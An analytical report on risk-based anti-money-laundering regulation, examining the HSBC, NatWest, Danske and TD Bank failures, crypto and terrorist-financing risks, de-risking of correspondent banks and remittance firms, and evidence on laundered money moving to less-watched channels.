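Mexican and American officials had questioned the volume of dollars at HSBC Mexico, and US investigators traced drug money to accounts there. In December 2012 HSBC agreed to forfeit about $1.26 billion and pay $665 million in civil penalties. In return, prosecutors suspended the criminal charges.

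Rating the whole country high-risk would also have been crude, since most Mexican customers were honest. But the American bank had better evidence than a country rating. A simple comparison would have shown that HSBC Mexico was sending it more banknotes than larger Mexican banks were sending to the United States.

### NatWest and the gold dealer

NatWest's first rating of Fowler Oldfield, a small gold dealer in Bradford, was correct. In 2011 the bank turned the company down as too risky, then accepted it as a high-risk customer after the relationship manager, the employee responsible for the account, argued its case. The company expected to turn over about £15 million a year, and the bank was not supposed to handle any of its cash. This account is unusually reliable because Cockerill (2021), in *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) -v- National Westminster Bank Plc*, sentenced the bank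 on facts that the bank and the prosecution had agreed.

In 2013 NatWest re-rated its corporate customers in bulk, mostly using data already on its systems. An earlier clean-up of industry codes had changed Fowler Oldfield's listed business from "precious metals" to "wholesale of metals and metal ores". This probably explains why its rating fell from high to low that December, although the bank never established exactly what happened. The relationship manager raised the rating to medium four months later, and it stayed there until March 2016.

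Many of the bank's checks weren't working, so the downgrade made less difference than one might expect. NatWest's policy required a review of high-risk customers at least once a year, but Fowler Oldfield never had one, even while it was rated high-risk. The monitoring software had no special rules for high-risk customers until 2016, and it treated cash paid in at the bank's cash centres as cheques. The staff who investigated alerts did not look up the customer's rating.

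Fowler Oldfield began depositing large amounts of cash in November 2013, a month before the downgrade. Its monthly cash deposits rose from about £149,000 to £2.4 million by the following June, and its daily deposits peaked at £1.8 million. Over five years it paid in about £365 million, including £264 million in cash. Some of the cash arrived in black bin bags that tore under the weight, and at least one branch ran out of room in its safes.

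Many employees found the deposits suspicious. At one cash centre, staff worried about the number of Scottish banknotes and a musty smell that suggested long storage, so they formed a team to watch the deposits. Between November 2013 and June 2016, employees filed 11 internal reports and the software raised 10 alerts. The investigators relied too heavily on the relationship manager's explanations. Their office was new, many of them soon left, and managers emphasised closing alerts within 30 days. Closing an alert also made the software classify similar activity as normal, which made another alert less likely.

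NatWest did not file a suspicious activity report about Fowler Oldfield itself until June 2016, when West Yorkshire Police told the bank they were investigating the company. In December 2021 a court fined NatWest £264.8 million, in the first criminal conviction of a bank under Britain's 2007 money-laundering regulations.

Cockerill found no criminal intent. The bank made a small loss on the customer, so a desire for profit doesn't explain the wrong rating. A general refusal to spend money doesn't explain it either, since NatWest's parent group had authorised £700 million for anti-money-laundering systems between 2010 and 2015. The 30-day target is better evidence for the charge about paperwork. Managers could easily measure how fast investigators closed alerts, and many investigators put speed ahead of finding out where the cash came from.

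### Danske Bank and its supervisors

Danske Bank knew that its Estonian business had risky customers. When it acquired the business in 2007, it took on about 3,500 customers from outside the Baltic states, mainly from Russia and other former Soviet countries, and adopted special procedures for them. But head office paid the branch little attention. Danske's directors later argued that they had to rely on the bank's controls because Estonia was such a small part of the group.

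At the end of 2013, the Estonian branch held about 0.5% of the group's assets, but it earned about 2% of the group's profit before loan losses. Almost all of the branch's profit came from its non-resident customers. A head office that ranked its branches by assets would have put Estonia near the bottom, even though its high profit for its size was a reason to examine it early.

The bank did not connect the branch's computer systems to the group's, and it did not compensate with closer oversight. In practice, the branch's compliance staff and internal auditors reported to its chief executive. According to Denmark's financial supervisor, these weaknesses affected every layer of control (Danish FSA, 2019).

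About 15,000 non-resident customers moved some DKK 1,500 billion (€200 billion) through the branch between 2007 and 2015. The bank's own investigators considered a large part of this suspicious but did not establish how much was criminal. They concentrated on about 10,000 of these customers. The branch had reported 653 of them to Estonia's financial intelligence unit, which had itself inquired about 1,007 of them.

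Supervisors in both countries received several warnings. European law made the Estonian supervisor responsible for anti-money-laundering checks at the branch, and the Danish FSA responsible for how Danske governed the whole group. When Russia's central bank warned the Danish FSA in 2007, the FSA asked Danske, which replied that there was no problem. The Estonian supervisor raised concerns in 2012 and again in 2013, after another Russian warning, and both times the Danish FSA put the questions to Danske. In 2012 the FSA found Danske's first answer too vague and asked for more information, then concluded from a description of the bank's procedures that the controls were satisfactory.

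The Danish FSA followed a risk-based approach throughout. Until July 2017 it had only three or four people working on money laundering, and they averaged 7.6 inspections a year in a sector that now has about 1,400 supervised institutions. Because of its risk ratings, they concentrated on the largest banks, Danske above all. The FSA inspected Danske's anti-money-laundering controls in Denmark five times between 2010 and 2017. It also sent inspectors to the Estonian branch, where the laundering took place, in 2009 and 2011, but they went to examine the branch's loans, and no one was sent to look for laundering there.

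The Danish FSA rejects the criticism that it trusted Danske too readily. It points out that it asked for more details, that branch employees apparently hid their conduct from head office, and that the Estonian inspections of 2007 and 2009 had found nothing on the scale that later emerged. It also offered several times in 2013 to join an Estonian inspection. The Danish FSA's *Comment re. Estonia* (2019) repeats that the division of responsibility was clear, whereas Finantsinspektsioon, the Estonian supervisor, has called its Danish counterpart the bank's "primary home supervisor". The law seems to favour the Danish reading. But a supervisor adds little information of its own when it passes a warning to the bank and the bank's answer back to the sender.

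One of the banks that handled dollar payments for Danske's Estonian branch ended the relationship in July 2013. That December, a manager in Estonia told senior staff in Copenhagen about a British-registered customer that claimed to be dormant while holding almost $1 million at the branch. Auditors confirmed serious problems. Two Estonian inspections in 2014 found that the branch wasn't following its own procedures. Danske finished closing the non-resident business in January 2016, but it did not examine past transactions until the press exposed the affair in 2017.

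In 2018 the Danish FSA issued eight orders and eight reprimands, and eventually raised Danske's estimated capital needs by at least DKK 10 billion. The largest penalty came from the United States, where Danske agreed in 2022 to forfeit $2 billion for misleading American banks about the Estonian customers and the controls on them, according to the Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*. About $672 million of the total payout went to Danish authorities as a criminal fine, according to *U.S. judge accepts Danske Bank guilty plea in $2 billion pact*. The American banks, like the supervisors, had relied on Danske's description of its own customers.

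### TD Bank and the unmonitored payments

The main failure at TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, was its choice of which transactions to monitor. The bank deliberately excluded all domestic automated clearing-house payments (the electronic transfers Americans use for wages and bills), most cheques and many other types of transaction. These made up 92% of its transaction volume between January 2018 and April 2024, or about $18.3 trillion, according to Westfair Online's report on the settlement.

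The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* describes a bank that failed for almost ten years to update its controls for risks it knew about, because executives prioritized a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets were not supposed to grow. TD's omission of these payments was not based on evidence that they were safe.

Morristown Minute's *TD Bank Faces $1.8 Billion in Penalties for Bank Secrecy Act* reports that laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. That is about 0.004% of the $18.3 trillion that TD failed to monitor, so the larger figure is almost no guide to how much of the money was criminal. One network moved over $470 million through accounts in other people's names and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. Better software might have exposed this network sooner, but some of the staff who would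 have had to act on an alert were helping the network.

A Justice Department criminal investigation exposed the failures, and the department had charged more than two dozen people, including five TD employees, by the time the bank settled. In October 2024 TD pleaded guilty to conspiracy to launder money, among other offences, and agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). This was the largest penalty ever imposed under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American anti-money-laundering law. Monaco said in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank's Guilty Plea* that the department had never before sought the law's maximum daily fine against a financial institution. Three financial regulators also acted the same day, according to Compliance & Enforcement. White & Case's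 *Lessons Learned from DOJ's First Money Laundering Plea* puts the total fines at $3 billion and notes that the bank also had to accept a cap on its assets.

### Wrong, ignored or convenient

A better rating method would have helped HSBC and, to some extent, NatWest. It would have done little for Danske, which knew the customers were risky and kept them, or for TD, which knew its monitoring had gaps and left them open to save money. Profit also gave Danske a reason to move slowly. In June 2014, after the problems were known, its chief executive warned against leaving the Baltic business quickly. HSBC's motives are less clear. Prosecutors criticised it for understaffing its compliance department, and a low rating for Mexico reduced the number of alerts those staff had to read, but this doesn't prove that anyone chose the rating for that reason.

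None of these risks was new. Police and bankers had known for decades about drug cash, gold dealing and companies with hidden owners, and NatWest's own policy listed "cash for gold" businesses as an example of high risk. The cases are therefore weak evidence that sorting by risk misses novel dangers, but stronger evidence that a rating can stop reflecting what employees see. For example, a clerk who smelled Fowler Oldfield's banknotes had information about the company that was missing from the database.

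Random inspection might well have worked here. Anyone who compared Fowler Oldfield's application with a single month of its 2014 statements would have seen that the company was depositing millions of pounds in cash, even though the bank had agreed not to handle its cash.

### Crypto-assets: a risk that really was new

Crypto-assets are digital tokens that people can send to each other without a bank. Bitcoin, the first to become widely used, appeared in January 2009, and by 2011 customers of the online drug market Silk Road were paying with it. FATF published guidance on crypto-assets in 2015 but did not add them to its standards until October 2018. In June 2019 it added detailed duties for exchanges and similar businesses, including a requirement to pass on the names of the sender and recipient with a transfer.

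FATF extended its standards to crypto almost ten years after Bitcoin's launch and more than seven years after Bitcoin's first notorious criminal use. Countries then had to pass laws, and by April 2025 FATF counted only 40 of 138 assessed jurisdictions as largely compliant with the relevant Recommendation. Its review of crypto hubs is due in June 2027, more than eight years after the standards changed.

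The market grew much faster than this. All crypto-assets were worth about $200 billion when FATF acted in October 2018, and about $3 trillion three years later. Market value rises with the price even if nobody makes an extra payment, so it exaggerates the growth in use. Still, a country that took three years to draft and pass its law would have been regulating a market worth about 15 times as much as when it started.

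Britain's national risk assessment of 2015 rated digital currencies low risk for money laundering, and the government raised this to medium only in 2020. The first rating was defensible, because all the world's bitcoin was worth roughly $4 billion in 2015 and criminals could launder far more through banks. By the end of 2020 it was worth over 100 times as much. A rating based on present volume can be accurate when published but badly out of date by the next review, so fast-growing activities need earlier reviews even when they are small.

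But much of the delay had little to do with risk tiers. A uniform rule that applied to a fixed list of businesses would also have missed crypto exchanges until someone added them to the list. The United States moved sooner because its law already covered "money transmitters", a category defined by what a business does. In March 2013, four years after Bitcoin's launch, FinCEN told crypto exchanges that they were money transmitters and had to comply. A law with a broad scope can cover a new activity before anyone knows how to rate its risk.

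Stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar, have since raised the problem again. Their steady value makes them more practical than Bitcoin for payments. FATF reported in June 2025 that most illegal activity recorded on public crypto ledgers now involved them. People can pass stablecoins between private wallets without using a regulated firm, so duties on exchanges apply only when the money passes through one. But the companies that issue stablecoins can often freeze them, which gives authorities a control they lack over Bitcoin. The United States placed anti-money-laundering duties on these issuers in July 2025.

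### Rare events and small sums

Terrorist financing is a tail risk that reverses the usual order of money laundering, because the crime comes after the money moves. A terrorist may have earned the money legally, so a bank may find nothing wrong with it.

The staff of the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the September 2001 attacks, published a study of the plot's finances in 2004. They estimated that the plot cost between $400,000 and $500,000, of which about $300,000 passed through the hijackers' bank accounts in the United States. The hijackers opened accounts in their own names, received transfers from abroad, and withdrew cash from ATMs. The largest transfer was $70,000. No American financial institution filed a suspicious activity report about any of the hijackers before the attacks. The staff did not think the banks should have, because the transactions looked like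 those of other foreign students and visitors.

Fowler Oldfield deposited several times the cost of the whole plot on its busiest days, and NatWest still found reasons to close the alerts. Small payments are much harder to notice. Suppose a bank has a million customers and examines the 10,000 who move the most money. A plot that divides $300,000 among 19 people involves less than $16,000 each, so none of them would come near the top 10,000. If the bank lowered its threshold to include all 19, it might have to examine 200,000 people. About one in 10,500 of these would be a plotter, and the size of the payments wouldn't distinguish the plotters from the rest.

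To rate one customer's terrorism risk above another's, a bank needs a sign that distinguishes them. Multiplying the small chance of an attack by its enormous harm and calling the result high risk doesn't provide one, because the result applies equally to every customer with an ordinary account, though it may justify a large budget for preventing terrorism.

That sign usually has to come from outside the bank. In August 2001, American officials put two of the future hijackers on a watchlist. Both had held US bank accounts under their own names, so a request naming them could have found records that any score based on the amount of money would have missed. A uniform regime would have had the same difficulty as a risk-based one, because the fixed US reporting threshold for cash was $10,000 and the hijackers had little need to exceed it.

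### Which cases become public

Successful ratings seldom leave a public record. If a bank correctly rates a gold dealer as high risk and turns it away, there is no court case. If the bank files a useful report, secrecy laws usually forbid it from disclosing that. By contrast, a failure like NatWest's can lead to a police investigation, a guilty plea and a 33-page account by the judge.

Publicized cases can make a good rating system look useless. A bank might put 900,000 customers in its low tier and 100,000 in its high tier. The low tier contains 90 launderers and the high tier 900, so a high-tier customer is 90 times as likely to be one. The bank quietly finds most of the launderers in the high tier and closes their accounts. Police later uncover five large schemes in the low tier. Every case that reaches the newspapers concerns a customer the bank had rated low, even though its ratings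 separate high-risk customers from low-risk ones well.

The known failures are also a skewed sample of all failures. Fowler Oldfield's cash was too bulky to go unnoticed indefinitely, and a manager at Danske wrote to head office. Laundering may never become a case if the sums are modest and employees keep quiet. Cases with large fines also attract the most attention, and American prosecutors can impose such fines mainly on banks that deal in dollars.

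Case files can therefore show how a rating fails, step by step, but not how often ratings fail. They also can't show that uniform rules would have done better, and older cases show uniform rules failing too. In 1985 the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report $1.2 billion in cash shipments to and from foreign banks. American law then required banks to report any large cash transaction, but let them exempt established businesses that regularly handled a lot of cash. The Bank of Boston had exempted two property companies controlled by the city's leading crime family.

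## De-risking: what happens to customers rated as risky

A bank that has paid a large fine over a risky customer can respond by checking such customers more carefully or by refusing to serve them. FATF's *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences* (2021) defines de-risking as ending or restricting business with clients, or categories of clients, "to avoid, rather than manage, risk". A bank does this when it drops every money-transfer firm, or every bank in a country, without looking at each one. Closing one account after examining it isn't de-risking, and FATF's standards require a bank to end a relationship whose risk it can't manage.

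### Who loses an account

Other banks are among the customers most affected. A small bank in Jamaica may have no branch in New York, so it keeps a dollar account at an American bank, which makes and receives payments for it. Bankers call this correspondent banking. The American bank handles payments for people it has never met and relies on the Jamaican bank to check who they are.

Remittance firms send migrants' wages home. They collect many small payments, often in cash, and need a bank account to move the total abroad. Charities in war zones have to pay staff and suppliers in places where armed groups or people under sanctions may be nearby.

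*Unintended Consequences of Anti–Money Laundering Policies for Poor Countries* (Lowery and Ramachandran, 2015), a report for the think tank Center for Global Development, puts remittances from migrant workers at $440 billion a year, more than three times foreign aid. It describes how Barclays told more than 140 British remittance firms in 2013 that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, which had no other large British bank and was a major channel for money to Somalia. HSBC closed the accounts of several charities and other non-profits, including the Cordoba Foundation, which received British government money for work to prevent terrorism.

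### An account that doesn't pay

Suppose a small remittance firm pays its bank £6,000 a year in fees and costs £2,000 to serve, so the bank makes £4,000. The bank then rates the firm high-risk. Enhanced checks now take 70 hours of a compliance officer's time each year at £60 an hour, plus £1,500 for an outside review of the firm's controls. These checks cost £5,700 in total, so the bank loses £1,700 a year.

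The risk of a fine adds to the bank's loss. If each year there is a one in 20,000 chance that the firm will expose the bank to a £50 million penalty, the expected cost is another £2,500, and the loss grows to £4,200. The bank therefore has a reason to close the account even if it doesn't think the firm is dishonest. If the firm were ten times as large and needed only the same checks, the bank would make £34,300 before allowing for fines. This helps explain why large remittance firms kept their accounts when small ones lost theirs.

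Unclear rules add to the cost, because a bank that doesn't know how many checks will satisfy its supervisor may pay for more checks than it needs. The calculation also leaves out losses to the migrants who use the firm, because those losses don't appear in the bank's accounts.

### Asking banks for their reasons

The early evidence came mostly from interviews and cases like Barclays. Lowery and Ramachandran acknowledged that the data were "too weak to make systemic judgments". An exploratory study for Oxfam and the Global Center on Cooperative Security, published the same year, also relied heavily on interviews and described several motives, including profit, reputation and fear of penalties.

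Surveys reached more banks, but the answers depended on who was asked. The World Bank surveyed banks and their regulators in 2015, and *Who's driving the ship?* (Nance and Tsingou, 2020) compares the two groups' answers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among large economies, also surveyed banks for a 2017 report. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2019 survey of banks exposed to de-risking, mostly in eastern Europe, central Asia and north Africa. Of the 131 banks invited, 91 completed the survey.

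| Survey | Who answered | Reasons given for lost relationships |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank, 2015 | Large banks | Concern about money laundering and terrorist financing 95%; overall appetite for risk 85%; low profit 80% |
| World Bank, 2015 | Banking authorities | Low profit was the most common; concern about money laundering and terrorist financing 48% |
| Financial Stability Board, 2017 | Banks that ended relationships | Change of business strategy about 40%; no longer profitable or cost-effective about a third; compliance and reputation about 22% |
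| Borchert and colleagues, 2019 | Banks that use correspondents | Too little business to justify the cost of checks 37%; stricter enforcement 32%; less demand from customers 3% |

Each group had a reason to favour its own answer. Banks wanted lighter regulation, and regulators didn't want the blame. A local bank that loses its correspondent may be given only a polite version of the reason. Still, the very low figure for customer demand makes it unlikely that most of these relationships ended only because nobody needed them.

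The US Government Accountability Office surveyed banks near the Mexican border for a 2018 report and estimated that about 80% had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. The figure counts every bank that closed at least one such account, so it doesn't show how many customers lost accounts or how many of the closures were justified.

Official reviews in Europe add less independent evidence than you would expect from their number, because reviews that agree may be repeating the same few surveys. For example, the EBA's 2022 opinion warned that dropping whole categories of customers can be a sign of poor risk management. Its assessment drew on responses to a public call for input and on earlier reports, including three FATF publications and a study for the British regulator.

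### Counting the relationships

Payment records are a better guide to scale. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) uses data from SWIFT, the messaging network that carries most instructions for cross-border payments. The number of active correspondents fell by 20% between 2011 and 2018, with declines ranging from 12% in northern America to 30% in Latin America. Almost every country lost some. The number of country-to-country routes in use fell from 10,800 to 9,800.

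The decline continued. BIS's *Correspondent banking trends persisted in 2020, even as payment landscape changed* (2021) reports a further fall of 4% in 2020, which brought the total since 2011 to about 25%. The value of payments rose by 7% that year. (BIS is the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.)

Fewer relationships therefore didn't mean less money moving through the network. Some payments may have taken longer routes through several banks, but the public data don't track payments from start to finish. The count is also crude because CPMI, the committee of central banks that publishes it, treats a correspondent as active if it sends or receives one message in a year. A bank that handles a single payment counts as much as one that handles thousands.

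A 20% cut matters more to a country that starts with few correspondents. Nance and Tsingou cite 2018 figures showing that 15 jurisdictions had fewer than 20 relationships each, while most jurisdictions had more than 100. Most of the 15 were small dependent territories with fewer than 200,000 people. *Policy Responses to De-risking* (Woodsome, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2018), the Center for Global Development's follow-up report, found that the situation had partly stabilised and that no country was at risk of losing all access to international payments. But many remittance firms and charities were still having trouble.

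The effect on prices is less clear. Rice and von Peter found that sending money cost more in countries with fewer correspondents, but saw little evidence that costs were rising. But the local banks that answered Borchert and colleagues' survey reported that correspondent services had become 35% more expensive between 2017 and 2019. Both findings could be right if local banks absorbed the increase or passed it on to exporters rather than migrants.

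### What a lost relationship costs

Exporters need correspondent banks to receive payment from abroad, and also use them for letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay once the exporter proves it has shipped the goods. Borchert and colleagues studied what happened to exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey when local banks lost these services. They used data on which of 23 banks had lost a correspondent, when they lost it, and where each bank had branches to compare exporters in affected towns with similar exporters in towns where no surveyed bank had yet lost a correspondent. The main sample contained 23,751 firms in 706 places.

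Firms in affected towns were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export in the first year and 35.2 points less likely after four years. Their export revenue was 53% lower after two years, and they made up only part of the loss by selling more at home. Employment was about 12% lower after four years.

A later analysis matched each exporter to its own main bank instead of to every bank in town. Affected firms were 19.8 percentage points less likely to export after four years, and their export revenue was 57% lower, according to *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), a column by two of the researchers reprinted by IPP Media. The paper itself, *Broken Relationships* by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, reports in the version accepted by the *Review of Financial Studies* that small and medium-sized firms suffered most and that some closed.

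Both methods show an effect in the same direction, but their estimates of how many firms stopped exporting differ considerably. Both also depend on only 23 banks. If a few of those banks were in trouble for other reasons, the results for many of the thousands of exporters in the sample would be misleading in the same way. The researchers reduced this risk by controlling for local lending and banks' capital, and the two groups of exporters had followed broadly similar paths beforehand.

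The study measures the harm from losing a correspondent bank, whatever the reason, so it doesn't establish that the correspondent was wrong to leave. An honest exporter can lose sales even when the correspondent left because the exporter's bank had poor controls.

### Policy, profit, sanctions or mergers

FATF's 2021 review concluded that concern about profit was the main cause of de-risking and that anti-money-laundering rules were a related factor. It also acknowledged that compliance costs sometimes reduce profits directly. De Koker and Casanovas (2024) object in *'De-Risking', De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* that several of the other causes FATF has named, such as profitability and reputation, are closely linked to these rules.

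In the example of the invented remittance firm, the bank would keep the account if either the checks and fines disappeared or the fees doubled. People can therefore truthfully blame regulation or low profit for the closure, so the dispute is partly about labels. FATF has an obvious interest in blaming low profit rather than its own standards.

The pattern of withdrawals gives some support to both. In Rice and von Peter's analysis, countries that FATF repeatedly listed as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more of their correspondents than others. Countries with a reputation for corruption also lost more, while those with growing economies and trade lost fewer. These are correlations across countries, and the researchers call them preliminary. One would also hope to see this pattern if banks were responding to risk. Banks that withdraw from a country with poor controls might be de-risking,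 or they might have looked carefully at each bank there first.

Mergers explain little of the decline in correspondent banking. Rice and von Peter point out that most large bank mergers happened before 2012, and they found that growing concentration among a country's banks had no clear effect once they allowed for other factors. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent Banking and “De-Risking” Issues* (2022) adds that new cyber-security standards have made correspondent relationships more expensive, and banks would face this expense even if there were no money laundering.

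Sanctions are harder to separate from anti-money-laundering policy. In Rice and von Peter's data, countries that spent longer under US sanctions did not tend to lose more correspondent banks, and South Sudan gained some. But fines for breaking sanctions may have frightened banks everywhere. In June 2014 BNP Paribas agreed to pay $8.9 billion for violating American sanctions, after setting aside only $1.1 billion. Borchert and colleagues treat this as a turning point, because correspondent banking became steadily more concentrated afterwards. The same compliance department usually handles both sets of rules, so a sanctions fine can lead a bank to close a remittance firm's account even if nobody suspects the firm of money laundering.

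Nance and Tsingou are sceptical of the claim that regulation had gone too far. An American regulator mentioned de-risking in 2013, FATF's president raised it in July 2014, and by late 2015 the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the G20 had all published reports. The first direct data, from a World Bank survey, came only in 2015. Nance and Tsingou conclude that banks had "found their voice" and were using the issue to push back against regulation. They add that banks rarely put their fines in context. HSBC's settlement over Mexico, for example, cost it less than two months of its average profit at the time.

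Their evidence on timing comes from official speeches, web searches and social media, which show when people started talking about de-risking but not whether their claims were true. The later payment data confirmed that relationships were disappearing. But Nance and Tsingou are right that a closed relationship isn't necessarily a case of de-risking, and most of the figures count only closures. Anti-money-laundering enforcement very probably contributed to the decline. The surveys and country patterns both support this, but they aren't enough to estimate what percentage of the decline it caused.

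### Why banks do more than the law requires

De Koker and Casanovas call excessive caution "over-compliance". Their main evidence comes from interviews with South African bank compliance officers in 2011. The law allowed simpler identity checks for a basic account aimed at people on low incomes, but many banks didn't use them. Fourteen reasons for this emerged from the interviews and two later workshops.

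Some of the banks' reasons had nothing to do with the customers' risk. Changing a bank's computer systems was expensive and could take years. Compliance officers expected the law to become stricter and didn't want to change their procedures twice. Banks with foreign owners followed the foreign rules. Some managers preferred one strict procedure for everyone because they didn't trust branch staff to use discretion. Officers also worried about fines and their own careers, and hoped that a cautious bank would get more lenient treatment if something went wrong.

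South Africa had fixed rules at the time, so the study can't show how banks behave under a risk-based regime. De Koker and Casanovas argue that the same pressures apply under such a regime too, and may be stronger, because the bank has to defend its own judgement of risk. They also criticise risk assessments that treat the consequences of a $100 transaction as seriously as those of a $100,000 one. Treating them alike can be sensible for terrorism, as the small payments behind the September 2001 attacks show, but applying this approach generally gives small institutions higher ratings than they deserve.

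Supervisors did tell banks not to reject whole classes of customer. In March 2014 Thomas Curry, then head of the American regulator of national banks, urged them to evaluate customers individually. The BNP Paribas settlement followed three months later. In October FATF condemned the "wholesale cutting loose" of entire classes of customer. De Koker and Casanovas think that fines influenced banks more than these statements did, and that supervisors weakened the statements further by seldom asking banks to justify a refusal. A bank could be fined heavily for keeping a customer involved in financial crime, but usually faced no penalty for rejecting a legitimate one.

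They suggest giving customers a legal right to basic payment services and having supervisors review banks' reasons for refusing customers. Either measure would discourage banks from being needlessly cautious. But a right to an account could force a bank to keep a customer it can't monitor properly, so the law would need an exception for serious, documented risks.

### The 2025 amendment

FATF's standards had a similar imbalance. They required stricter checks where risk was high but only permitted lighter checks where it was low. FATF's 2021 review suggested that this imbalance may have discouraged governments and firms from using lighter checks, and found that the countries that most needed exemptions to bring people into the banking system used them too little.

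In February 2025 FATF revised Recommendation 1 and related standards. Countries now have to allow and encourage simplified measures where risk is lower. FATF also replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate" in describing how measures should relate to risk, and told supervisors to take account of the steps firms have already taken to reduce their risks, to avoid over-compliance. In June it published new guidance on extending access to financial services.

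It is too early to tell how much difference this has made, because governments have to change their rules before banks can change their systems. CPMI's series of annual counts ended as planned with the data for 2022, so it can't show any effect on correspondent banking. The Dutch experience is not encouraging. Banks there had already agreed standards for lighter checks, but in December 2025 the central bank still found customers struggling with the burden.

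The South African interviews suggest that permission alone won't be enough, because banks there already had it. Encouragement from supervisors might help, provided that a bank that follows it doesn't face a fine when one low-risk customer turns out to be a criminal.

The amendment also does little to help directly the customers most likely to lose their accounts. Simplified measures are for low-risk customers, and banks often rate remittance firms, charities in war zones and small foreign banks as high-risk. These customers would benefit if banks used the time saved on low-risk accounts to assess each high-risk customer individually, but a bank could just as easily keep the savings.

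## Whether money moves to less-watched channels

A launderer who loses a bank account, or expects hard questions about one, may give up or take the money elsewhere. He could switch to another firm in the same tier, such as a second bank with the same supervisor. He could move to a lower tier, where firms have anti-money-laundering duties but apply lighter checks. Or he could leave the regulated perimeter and use a business that has no such duties, as is still the case for most American estate agents.

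Moving money to another bank in the same tier does the least damage to the regime, because the new bank has the same duties as the old one and may notice what the old one missed. If the money moves to a lower tier, someone might still file a report, but outside the regulated perimeter no one is required to look for suspicious activity.

### Measuring money that hides

Researchers can count the money that leaves a bank, but they can seldom tell how much of it was criminal or where it went next. FIAU's *Money Laundering in the Real Estate Sector* (2026), a research review by Malta's financial intelligence unit, cites recent estimates of laundering that range from 1% to 6% of GDP. With a range that wide, researchers can't use the estimates to tell whether a new rule moved a few billion euros from one channel to another.

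Economists get around this without identifying individual dirty deposits. They compare affected and unaffected places before and after a rule changes, much as Gara and colleagues compared inspected and uninspected banks in Italy. If deposit growth slows only in towns with a lot of drug trafficking, the new rule probably explains the difference, provided nothing else changed there at the same time.

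Displacement can distort the comparison, though. Suppose two towns have £100 million of deposits each, and new checks drive £10 million out of the first. If the money leaves the country, the towns end up with £90 million and £100 million, and the researcher correctly reports an effect of £10 million. If launderers move the money to the second town instead, the totals are £90 million and £110 million, and the rule looks twice as effective even though the banks hold as much dirty money as before. A good study therefore also checks the places where the money might have gone.

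### Colombia's drug money

In July 2008 Colombia's financial regulator told banks to set up systems for managing laundering risk and let each bank design its own. In *Drug money and bank lending*, Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams (2026) found that deposits then declined in municipalities with a lot of drug trafficking. They used past cocaine seizures to measure each municipality's exposure to the trade.

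In an earlier draft, Slutzky and colleagues found that annual deposit growth fell by an extra 1.2 percentage points where exposure was one standard deviation higher. Growth had averaged 9.5% before the rule. The fall became noticeable only after about 18 months, when banks had built their systems and prosecutors were suddenly receiving more than twice as many laundering cases. Seizures are an imperfect guide to trafficking because bribed police may not seize anything. But the result was similar when the researchers counted only seizures by the armed forces, which they considered less prone to local corruption.

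Slutzky and colleagues considered whether launderers had simply taken their cash to banks in other towns. They reasoned that launderers usually send money abroad once it is in a bank, so a change of town should have left those transfers intact. Instead, Colombians' financial claims on five high-risk jurisdictions, including Switzerland and Jersey, fell by 32 to 37% relative to their claims on other countries. This is decent evidence that launderers did not just change branches, but it is less conclusive than it looks. The G20 was pressing tax havens to give up bank secrecy in the same period, which could have driven Colombian money out of them regardless of what happened in Colombia.

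The test also can't detect money that never entered a bank. A footnote in the draft suggests that launderers may have turned to illegal gold mining, which would be movement outside the perimeter. It cites an official report that 63% of the mining sector was operating illegally by 2011, up from 36% a decade earlier. However, some of that increase may have come before the bank rule, and rising gold prices gave miners another reason to expand.

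The Colombian rule affected honest businesses too. Banks that had relied on deposits from drug-trafficking areas lent less elsewhere, and small firms that borrowed from those banks lost sales and invested less.

### From small banks to large ones

American enforcement became much tougher in late 2012, around the time of HSBC's settlement over Mexico. *The Weight of Compliance* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2026) compares counties that the White House had designated as drug-trafficking areas with other counties between 2010 and 2016. Relative to the other counties, small banks' branch numbers in the drug-trafficking counties fell by about 2.6 to 2.8%, and total deposits rose by 2 to 3%. Large banks expanded there, and the total number of branches didn't detectably change.

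Compliance costs probably explain much of this. An industry survey put the cost of anti-money-laundering compliance at 0.83% of assets for small banks and 0.08% for large ones. A small bank needs much of the same software and staff training but has less business to pay for it.

This is movement within a tier, and for banking in general it seems to have been complete. Its effect on laundering is uncertain because Ağca and colleagues can't separate clean deposits from dirty ones. Banks filed disproportionately more suspicious activity reports in the affected counties afterwards, but the large banks may have been better at spotting laundering, filed more reports to protect themselves, or attracted more criminals. The evidence for a shift in branches is also weaker than the evidence for a shift in deposits. When the researchers compared each drug-trafficking county only with similar counties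 in its own state, the effect on branches became too small to distinguish from chance.

Ağca and colleagues also looked for signs that money had left the banks. Launderers often mix dirty cash with the takings of a bar or convenience store, so the number of such businesses should have risen if criminals were using them instead of bank accounts. It fell by about 3% relative to other businesses in the same counties. House prices rose, but they rose more in poorer neighbourhoods, where easier credit probably mattered more than launderers buying property.

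Money can also move to banks across a border. Aldama-Navarrete found in *Dark Banking?* that cartel activity in Mexico increased local bank deposits, and that money flowed into American bank branches along the border after Mexicans elected a "law-and-order" government. Some of it may have belonged to honest families and businesses that feared the violence. The criminal part had moved to another country but was still in regulated banks.

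### Countries under closer watch

Banks keep their customers' ratings secret, so outsiders can't easily see when customers move from a high tier to a low one. FATF's lists provide a rough substitute. When FATF puts a country on its grey list, many foreign banks treat payments to and from that country as riskier, and a launderer might prefer a country that isn't listed.

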